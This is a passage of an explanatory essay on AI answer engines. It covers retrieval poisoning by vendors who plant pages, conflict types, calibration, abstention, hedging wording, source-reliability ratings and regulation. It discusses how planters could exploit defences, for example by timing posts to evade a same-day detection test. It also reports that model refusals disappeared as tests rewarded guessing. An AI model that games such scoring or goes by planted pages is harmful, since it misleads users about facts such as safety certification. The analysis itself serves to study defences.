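Stability doesn't necessarily benefit users. In most of the simulations that varied how much the engine relied on its own knowledge, giving all the credit to the closest page produced more relevant answers and citations, even though publishers kept editing their pages. But the model measures relevance, not truth, so a false page that matches the question counts as a success. The main simulations were also very simple, with five publishers and points in two dimensions.

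Honest publishers probably have less freedom to edit their pages than planters do. A museum can't change its page much before the page stops describing the museum. A GEO vendor has to keep the client's name and the praise for the client, but can change almost everything else. When the bicycle brand's campaign moved away from ranked lists in September 2026, 71 of its 80 new articles used other formats.

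Researchers should test a defence against attackers who know how it works and can try again after failing. They could give the attackers a fixed budget and report how much it cost to change an answer. For a majority vote over ten pages, that would include the cost of getting six planted pages retrieved, which a test with one planted page can't measure.

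## How should an answer report disagreement and doubt?

Even with a good defence, an answer engine will often have pages that disagree, and how it should report the disagreement depends on the cause. If two pages give different populations for a town because one uses an older census, presenting the figures as rival opinions would wrongly suggest that the population is disputed.

### Five kinds of conflict

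*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements between search results into types and proposes a response to each. The team, mostly at Google Research, also built a benchmark of 458 questions. The last column of the table shows how many fell into each type.

| Kind | Example | What the answer should do | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? Pages give 10 April 1912 or just April 1912. | Answer directly, without expressing doubt | 161 |
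| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city. | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Some pages report benefits and others advise against it. | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 or 38. | Use the latest figure, perhaps mentioning older ones | 62 |
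| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives the wrong date. | Ignore the inaccurate page | 5 |

The researchers took the questions from collections that were likely to produce conflicts, so the numbers don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches. Only five questions involved misinformation, and the researchers suggest this is because search engines already demote misleading pages. The labels could also have missed some misinformation, since a false claim repeated on every page would look like no conflict. Even the *Prison Break* error seems to be an honest mistake, because the wrong date was the day the season ended.

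Models often misidentified the kind of conflict. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65% of the time, while always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%. Without help, the models responded in the recommended way to about 64% of the questions. Telling them the kind of conflict raised this by 24 points on average, and having them identify it before answering raised it by nine.

That extra step helped most with conflicting opinions, where a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering scored 73% with the step and 36% without it. On questions with no conflict, the step slightly lowered the score, from 78% to 75%. When the researchers read 40 of this model's failures, they found that it often gave only one side of a real dispute, yet hedged (used wording that marks a claim as uncertain or disputed) on questions that had a clear answer. Builders therefore can't fix the problem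 by making a model more cautious about everything.

Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on 406 of the questions in October 2026 (*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*). Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right kind of conflict 70% of the time. Predicting the kind first had a less clear benefit than before. It raised the share of good responses from 88% to 92% when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them, but there was no gain when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Giving the model the correct kind helped with both judges.

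Khatri and colleagues also planted errors in 96 questions on which the pages agreed, rewriting one page for each question to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these cases as misinformation, compared with 3% of the unaltered ones. The researchers also tested 11 "decision models", which are cheaper and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of them rarely chose misinformation as the most likely label, but usually gave it a higher probability when a page was false. An engine could therefore treat even a modest probability of misinformation as a reason to check the sources again.

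The disagreement about the water filter could be any of three kinds. If the certifier hasn't updated its register, the conflict is due to outdated information and the nine articles are right. If the register lists the filter under another brand name, the sources are complementary. If the filter never passed, the articles are misinformation. Certification is a matter of fact in all three cases, so an answer that says "opinions differ" would be wrong.

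### Calibration

An engine needs an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right before it can choose suitable wording. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the engine's answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains this with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

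Calibration alone doesn't make an engine useful. Suppose that half of all filters are certified. An engine that always gives a 50% chance of certification is perfectly calibrated, but tells buyers nothing about any particular filter. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

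The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The table shows three invented engines that each answer 20 questions about filters.

| Engine | Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 of 20 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% | 18 of 20 | 0.09 |
| C | 90% | 14 of 20 | 0.25 |

Engine C is right more often than engine A, but its overconfidence cancels out the advantage. If engine C stated 70% confidence, its score would improve to 0.21 with the same answers.

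An average can also hide poor calibration on the questions where planted pages are most effective. Suppose an engine gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence. It gets 855 of 900 right on well-covered subjects, but only 45 of 100 right in data voids, such as questions about obscure products. The engine looks perfectly calibrated because it is right 90% of the time overall, but its answers in data voids are wrong more often than right. Builders should measure calibration separately for questions with few independent sources.

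### When is it worth answering?

Abstention means declining to give an answer because the evidence doesn't support one. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining scores zero. If the engine's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

The expected gain from answering is above zero when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. If the penalty equals the gain, the engine should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. If the penalty is three times the gain, the threshold is 75%, and if it is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%.

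*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that tests of language models state such a threshold in their instructions. Most tests instead give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This makes c zero, so a model should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Refusals had disappeared from NewsGuard's audits by August 2025, which fits this incentive, though the audits can't show the cause.

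A model may also have a threshold that nobody chose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, usually kept answering until its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula, that makes sense only if a wrong answer does less than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemma abstained more often when the researchers told it to use a higher threshold, so an engine's builders can at least partly control this.

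One wrong answer to a question can be more harmful than the opposite wrong answer. If an engine wrongly calls the water filter certified, a household may drink lead. If it wrongly calls the filter uncertified, the buyer may waste some time or choose another product. Suppose the penalty is 19 points for the first mistake and three for the second. The engine then needs to be more than 95% confident to answer "certified", but only more than 75% confident to answer "not certified".

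In the earlier invented figures, the probability that the filter is not certified was 56% if the nine articles were independent, and 97% if eight of them copied the ninth. At 56%, neither answer reaches its threshold, so the engine shouldn't give a verdict. But it can still report what it found:

> I could not confirm whether this filter is certified to remove lead. The certifier's register does not list it, although the register may be out of date or use another brand name. Nine seemingly independent articles describe it as certified, but they do not explain how the writers checked. Before relying on the filter, you could ask the manufacturer for the certificate number and check it with the certifier.

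At 97%, the engine should give a verdict:

> This filter is almost certainly not certified to remove lead, because the certifier's register does not list it. Nine articles describe it as certified, but eight of them appear to copy the ninth, which does not explain how its writer knew. If the manufacturer gives you a certificate number, you can check it with the certifier.

With the slower certifier described earlier, the probability that the filter is not certified would be only 69%, so the engine should not give a verdict. The answers leave out the percentages because they come from invented figures. A real engine should print a probability only if it has checked its calibration on similar questions.

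### Checking whether an answer admits a conflict

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced two measures of how well an answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the answer into claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. ConflictScore-Ratio measures how strongly the documents contradict the claims:

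ConflictScore-Ratio = average over claims of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Lower scores are meant to be better on both the count and the ratio. Suppose an answer claims only that the water filter is certified. Nine articles support the claim, and the register contradicts it if the missing entry counts as a contradiction. The count is then 1 and the ratio is 1/10. An answer that reports both the articles and the missing entry in one claim would score zero, because the method accepts partial support and each of the ten documents supports part of that claim.

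However, the answer "the filter is not certified" would have a ratio of 0.9, nine times worse than the false answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents as equally reliable, so it can detect that an answer has ignored a disagreement, but not which side the answer should have taken.

The researchers used the measures to test whether instructions could make models acknowledge conflicts. They had three models write short reports from web pages that disagreed on 100 questions. With no instruction about disagreement, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims conflicted with at least one document while agreeing with another. A request to hedge and consider all perspectives reduced this to 50%, as did a much more detailed set of rules. For Qwen3-32B, the short request reduced the share from 54% to 52%, but the detailed rules raised it to 56%.

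The test may underestimate what the instructions achieved. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the method can split the sentence into two claims, each of which conflicts with some of the documents. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the detailed rules, which told models to attribute information, did no better. An engine optimised for this score could learn to avoid the attribution that readers need.

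Telling a model exactly where its sources disagreed worked better than a general instruction to consider the evidence. The researchers gave models questions about common misconceptions, checked their answers for conflicts, and asked them to answer again with that information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 85% to 89%, compared with 87% for the general instruction. Among the questions with a detected conflict, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed five of 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one failure, a model abandoned its correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore because several authoritative-looking pages gave the wrong one.

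### A rule for answering, explaining or abstaining

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) lets the engine explain a disagreement, as well as answer or abstain. A small language model first scores how strongly each passage supports each possible answer. The system then converts each passage's scores into shares that add up to one, including a share for ignorance. For example, an article's shares might be 0.8 for "certified" and 0.2 for ignorance, while the register's are 0.8 for "not certified" and 0.2 for ignorance.

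To combine two passages, the system multiplies their shares for incompatible answers to measure the conflict, which here is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It then calculates:

uncertainty = (ignorance in one × ignorance in the other) + 0.6 × conflict

This gives 0.04 + 0.384, or about 0.42. The rest goes to the possible answers in proportion to their support. The system then follows this rule:

- If uncertainty is below 0.35, answer directly.
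- From 0.35 up to 0.65, describe the competing claims.
- At 0.65 or above, abstain and explain what further evidence would help.

With one article and the register, the engine would therefore explain the disagreement. Adding a second article exposes a weakness in the method, because the result then depends on the order in which the system combines the sources. If it combines the two articles first and then adds the register, uncertainty is 0.47 and the engine still explains the disagreement. If it starts with the register and adds the articles one at a time, uncertainty falls to 0.22 and the engine answers "certified" without a warning. This happens because each step discards part of the earlier conflict. The method also counts both articles in full even if one copied the other, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that it treats all passages as equally reliable.

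The method still did better than the systems the researchers compared it with. The table shows results for questions with ambiguous or unreliable evidence. An answer can count in more than one column.

| System | Made an unsupported or contradicted claim | Explained the conflict properly | Abstained or gave no definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68% | 12% | 5% |
| Corrective RAG, which checks retrieval quality | 45% | 35% | 25% |
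| EvidentialRAG | 35% | 51% | 39% |

Some of the improvement may come from answering less often, but the system still answered most ordinary questions that required facts from several passages. It abstained on 5% of them, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG. Its confidence was also better calibrated, with an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of about 12 percentage points, compared with 25 for ordinary RAG. All the systems used Llama 3 models, which are now old, so a current model might need the method less.

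The thresholds are less well supported than the general idea. When the researchers raised them to 0.50 and 0.80, the system made fewer unsupported claims and abstained less often, though it explained slightly fewer conflicts. A single uncertainty score also doesn't show whether an engine is uncertain because good sources disagree or because it found almost nothing. Readers need to know which, and in the second case the answer should say that no independent source turned up.

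### How readers respond to hedges and citations

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 people, some of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any other source. Half of the AI's answers were right. For some participants, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers.

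People who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. These results are a reason to write "I could not confirm" in the answer about the filter. But random hedges might do more harm with an engine that is usually right, because they would also make people doubt correct answers.

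Other studies found less benefit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. A hedge helps people only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, or prompts them to check the answer.

Small differences in wording can affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" may be due to chance. The range is still wide enough that builders should test which phrases readers associate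 with each level of confidence.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults, using answers from Google's AI Overviews. Colouring the text to show how confident the AI was reduced people's trust, whether the colours marked only doubtful passages or both doubtful and confident ones. The experiment didn't test marking only confident passages. People who saw the colours also clicked on fewer results and spent less time on the answers, so their lower trust apparently didn't make them more careful.

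In the same experiment, citations raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that even random citations increased trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although those who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

Citations can still help people judge an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. The effect may depend on whether people open the links and find something useful there. Since many won't, an engine should explain a source's important weaknesses in the answer itself.

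### False balance and false certainty

False balance means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to the journalistic ideal of giving both sides, which works for opinions but not for checkable facts. People who plant pages can exploit this ideal without getting the engine to endorse their claims. If the maker of an uncertified filter can get an engine to write that "sources disagree", some buyers will risk buying it. Some chatbots similarly described the Pravda network's stories as one side of "conflicting reports".

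Instructions to be balanced can make this worse. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) deals with planted pages that are accurate but argue for only one side. Its remedy is to instruct the model not to favour longer or more strongly worded documents, and to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. That may work well for a question such as whether unlimited holiday benefits employees, but for the water filter it could give a press release the same weight as the certifier's register.

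Users who express doubt seem to be a smaller cause of false balance, at least on well-known scientific questions. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution. When a user expressed doubt about climate change, none of the models shifted to false balance, and a Llama model stated the scientific consensus more firmly. But the same model's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker when the user was sceptical. The models had learned about all three subjects in training, so the results may not apply to obscure products that a model knows only from retrieved pages.

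An engine can make the opposite mistake by hiding a real dispute or an important exception. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It answered yes, although some of the pages it retrieved described exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. The answer should have mentioned those exceptions without presenting the general benefits of vaccination as an open question.

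An engine should judge whether a dispute is real by the evidence on each side, not by how many pages take each side. If separate trials of fasting get different results, the disagreement is real, and the answer should describe both results even if one has far more coverage. If a manufacturer contradicts a certifier about the certifier's own decision, there is usually no real dispute.

Sometimes the engine should leave a false claim out. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites evidence that a false claim can sway readers even when a fact-check comes with it. An answer about which technology journalists have won eating contests, for example, doesn't need to mention Germain's invented championship. But if the user has probably seen the claim already, as a buyer searching for the water filter would have, an answer that omits it may look uninformed. The engine should then mention the claim briefly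 and explain why it is unreliable.

### What a useful hedge contains

"Some sources disagree" makes readers less confident without helping them decide what to believe. A useful hedge identifies who makes each claim and how they could know. For example, "The manufacturer says the filter is certified, but the certifier does not list it" is still short, and most readers can see which source is in a better position to know.

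A hedged answer should also include what would settle the question. For the filter, that is a certificate number the certifier recognises. For a breaking news story, it might be a statement from the organisation involved, and for a medical dispute, a larger trial. If the reader has no way to settle the question, the answer should make that clear, because advice to "check other sources" could send them back to the same nine articles.

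An answer should state its doubt before the claim or in the same sentence. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France put its caveat in the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped. An answer that begins "The filter is certified, according to nine articles" has a similar problem even if the next sentence mentions the register, because someone may read or quote only the first sentence. Putting the register first also protects readers when another system shortens the answer.

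A hedge should cover only the claim in doubt. The engine may have good evidence for a filter's price and size but not for its certification, and a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to all three. If that warning appears on every answer, it can't help readers tell which answers to check.

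## Who should decide which sources count as reliable?

Any rule for weighing sources gives some institutions more influence than others. The companies that build answer engines currently write these rules, mostly in private, although governments have begun to pressure them.

A simple rule is to give more weight to sources with institutional standing, such as regulators, universities, professional bodies and established newspapers. These sources often have direct access to the facts and a reputation that someone planting false pages can't easily copy. An engine can also look up their standing in advance, which takes less work than investigating every page. In the test by Yao and colleagues, small models answered more accurately when they used only the three pages with the most authoritative addresses.

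If an engine ignored institutional standing, its answers would depend more on how well a page matches the question and how often a claim appears. GEO vendors sell both, so the engine still wouldn't be neutral. But there are serious objections to relying on standing.

### When official sources are wrong together

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne and labelled the statement a fact. Many health agencies and newspapers gave similar advice. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter arguing that people could catch the virus from tiny droplets that linger in indoor air. By the end of April 2021, the WHO was telling the public that the virus could spread this way in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms.

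An engine that always followed the most senior institution would have given a misleading answer for months. It could also have become overconfident if it had counted agencies as independent sources when they relied on the WHO.

Institutions' mistakes are a reason to weigh them more carefully, not to ignore them. In March 2020, many of the people who contradicted the WHO were selling cures or blaming mobile phone masts, and an engine that trusted them as much as the WHO would have given worse answers. The WHO's own scientific brief from the same week was more cautious than its post denying that the virus was airborne. The brief accepted that some hospital procedures could make it airborne. An engine should prefer an institution's detailed documents to its short public messages. It should also report a challenge from qualified critics who publish their evidence, even if official pages outnumber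 them.

### Newcomers and small firms

Judging sources by their standing can shut out people who haven't had the time or money to acquire it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's formula, for example, rated unknown sources below user-generated content. This exclusion may reinforce itself, since the sites that engines cite gain readers and links, which then make them look more authoritative.

But trusting an institution can also help a small firm. If a two-person company's water filter passes a certifier's test, the certifier's register lists it on the same terms as a multinational's. An engine that trusts the register therefore protects the small company from a rival that can pay for more articles. A company that can't afford the test is still at a disadvantage. The engine should say that this company's filter is not certified, without implying that it doesn't work.

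### Political bias in ratings

Ratings of news sites can favour one political side. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in December 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have objected to low scores.

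If right-leaning sites get lower reliability scores on average, the raters may be biased or the sites may publish more false claims. A better test of bias would compare left-leaning and right-leaning sites that have the same score. Checkers who couldn't see the outlets' names would examine a random sample of factual claims from each group. If 12% of the left-leaning sites' claims were false but only 6% of the right-leaning sites' were, the ratings would be too harsh on the right. The checkers could be biased too, so they should include people from the left and the right.

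Abandoning ratings wouldn't remove the problem. Dai and colleagues tested models without giving them outside ratings, and the models still favoured left-leaning articles, mostly because of the outlets' names.

### Where the state controls the media

Official sources are least useful on political questions in countries where the government controls the press. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), the Nature study that NPR described, Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers, translated into the same language, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the split was about even.

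That difference could simply mean that people write more favourably about China in Chinese. To look for the state's influence, the researchers compared a large open collection of Chinese web text with about 730,000 news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared extensive wording with those articles. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

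The researchers then further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripting itself matters.

Waight and colleagues also tested models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press was, the more the models tended to favour its government when asked in the local language instead of English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the much newer GPT-5.5. This part of the evidence is a correlation, and outsiders can't measure how much of the effect comes from state media because AI companies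 don't publish their training data.

The study is about training, not web search, but it shows a weakness in rating whole websites. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of those sites would have missed most of the text, which had presumably spread through copying.

Likelihood ratios work better for state media than a fixed ranking of institutions. A state newspaper's praise for a policy is no evidence that the policy is good if the paper would have praised it regardless, but its report of what a new law says may still be good evidence. An engine should therefore consider whether anyone in the country could safely publish a contradiction. Searching in a second language may help it find one.

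### What the companies say they do

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, tells them to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources", as NPR reports, and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude says Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even if this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Anthropic also told NPR that it designs Claude to note when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint. Google says that AI Overviews depend on its core search ranking and that it applies a higher standard to questions about health and money.

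These principles are sensible but leave the hard decisions open. In July 2020, for instance, a model following OpenAI's wording would still have had to decide whether the WHO or its critics had stronger scientific support. None of these statements specifies how much weight a government page gets relative to a newspaper, which sites the engine favours, or how a publisher could challenge the weight it is given in an answer.

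The companies also have their own interests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search illegally ranked several of Google's own services more favourably than competing ones. In the Fudan study, Baidu's assistant gave a fifth of its citations to a platform that Baidu owns. Such a preference can have an innocent technical cause, but a company that owns both the engine and some of the sources shouldn't be the only judge of those sources.

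### The United States: NewsGuard and the FTC

In May 2025 the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and customers. It was investigating whether advertising agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to keep ads off certain publishers' sites. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the demand retaliation for its journalism. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, replied that the demand was part of a broad competition inquiry with 17 such demands still outstanding.

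The FTC dropped its demand in April 2026, after settling with three advertising companies. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) bars one of them, Dentsu, from using certain lists to direct advertisements. The ban covers lists based on political viewpoints, including views about whether news is true, and lists based on another organisation's journalistic standards. Dentsu, which admitted no wrongdoing, may still use such a list if an advertiser expressly asks for it. According to the FTC, the six largest agencies are now all under orders that resolve similar allegations.

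NewsGuard argues that these orders stop it from selling its ratings to agencies. A federal judge declined to block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but did not decide whether the agency had retaliated. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing in October 2026 the judges questioned its lawyer about the harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

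The orders don't apply to answer engines, but they could affect the ratings these engines use. NewsGuard told the FTC that complying with the demand had cost it more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising service under investigation. A rating company that loses advertising customers has less money to check sites.

The FTC's concern about shared lists also applies to answer engines. If every engine used the same ratings, one rater's mistake could remove a site from all their answers. Banning engines from agreeing to use a common list would reduce that risk while letting each company choose its own raters.

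### Europe: publishers and Google's spam rule

In November 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into Google's rule against site reputation abuse, which penalises sites that rent space to outside advertisers. The Commission feared that the rule harmed a legitimate way for publishers to earn money, Eunews (2025) reported. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation Into Google's Search Policy* explains that the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give businesses fair and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, including in how it ranks results. Google, which could be fined up to 10% of its global revenue, called the inquiry "misguided", according to The Current.

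Google changed its spam policy to avert a fine, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). In August it lifted its manual penalties for users in the European Economic Area. The rule is unchanged elsewhere, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission had aimed to finish by November 2026, but it is unclear whether it has accepted the change as enough to close the case.

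A rented page may now reach an AI Overview more easily in Vienna than in New York. The inquiry is about fairness to publishers, who have good reason to want protection from a company that controls so much of their traffic. Readers have a separate interest in knowing when a casino's advertisement appears under a newspaper's name. A settlement could satisfy publishers and Google without protecting that interest.

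### China: the campaign against malicious GEO

Chinese regulators treat undisclosed promotion as a consumer-protection problem. Tang and colleagues report that China's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be identifiable, and that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online content that promotes goods or services. After the March 2026 consumer-rights broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI. In one bulletin, the agency called malicious marketing through GEO a form of data poisoning.

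Zhao Binghao, a professor cited by Caixin Global, argues that existing advertising and competition laws don't clearly define GEO abuse, liability for it or the penalties. Some companies have acted on their own. Tencent's Yuanbao assistant filters its sources in several stages, and Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature.

So far the authorities have pursued individual vendors and articles, not the networks behind them. The network that Tang and colleagues traced was still publishing new articles in September 2026. The campaign also leaves out the news articles that the state itself scripts, a large source of influence, because rules about advertising goods and services don't cover them.

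### Openness and gaming

More openness about how answer engines weigh sources would help outsiders find unfair or mistaken weights, but it could also help people plant pages. The proposed remedies differ in how much they would disclose.

| Remedy | Main benefit | What a planter could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Outsiders can judge whether the standards are fair | Which features to imitate |
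| Appeals | Wrongly demoted sites can get a correction | Which signal exposed a site |
| Source lists chosen by users | Readers can apply standards they trust | Which lists are worth getting onto |
| Outside audits | Experts can compare a site's weight with its accuracy | Little, if the test questions stay secret |
| Disclosure of paid content | Engines can discount advertising | Almost nothing |

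Publishing a criterion does little harm if the easiest way to meet it is to be honest. A filter company has a reason to get its product tested if an engine announces that it checks the certifier's register, but vendors will invent authors if the engine announces that it favours pages with named authors. Engines should publish the first kind of criterion and keep some details of their detection methods private. A vendor who knew that an engine used Tang and colleagues' test for same-day posting could space its posts two days apart.

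Appeals would most help newcomers, who have few other ways to correct a mistake. A useful reply would identify the pages that caused the problem, such as a newspaper's coupon section, without giving the exact threshold. Even then, a vendor could submit appeals for dozens of disposable sites and compare the replies. Requiring applicants to prove who owns each site would make this harder, but it could also deter honest publishers who need to stay anonymous.

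Letting users choose their own lists would suit political commentary, where people reasonably disagree about whom to trust. The Dentsu order similarly lets each advertiser ask for its own list. But user-chosen lists would be a poor way to settle facts about safety. If a household chose a list that left out the certifier, its water would still contain lead, so an engine should report the register's evidence whichever list the user prefers.

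Audits probably offer the most information for the least risk. A company could let auditors see its weights in confidence and publish only the overall results, including error rates for small sites and for each political leaning and language. The company shouldn't choose the test questions, which should include true claims that only a little-known site has reported. An auditor who depends on the company for income may be reluctant to publish bad results. Some audits don't need the company's help. Waight and colleagues, for example, compared answers in two languages using models that anyone could query.

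Disclosure of paid content gives people who plant sources almost no help, but it works only if publishers comply. Only honest publishers will label their advertisements, so an engine that simply penalised labelled pages would reward concealment. Governments can help because, unlike answer engines, they can demand payment records and fine people who hide advertising. They are much less suited to scoring news outlets, because those outlets report on governments.
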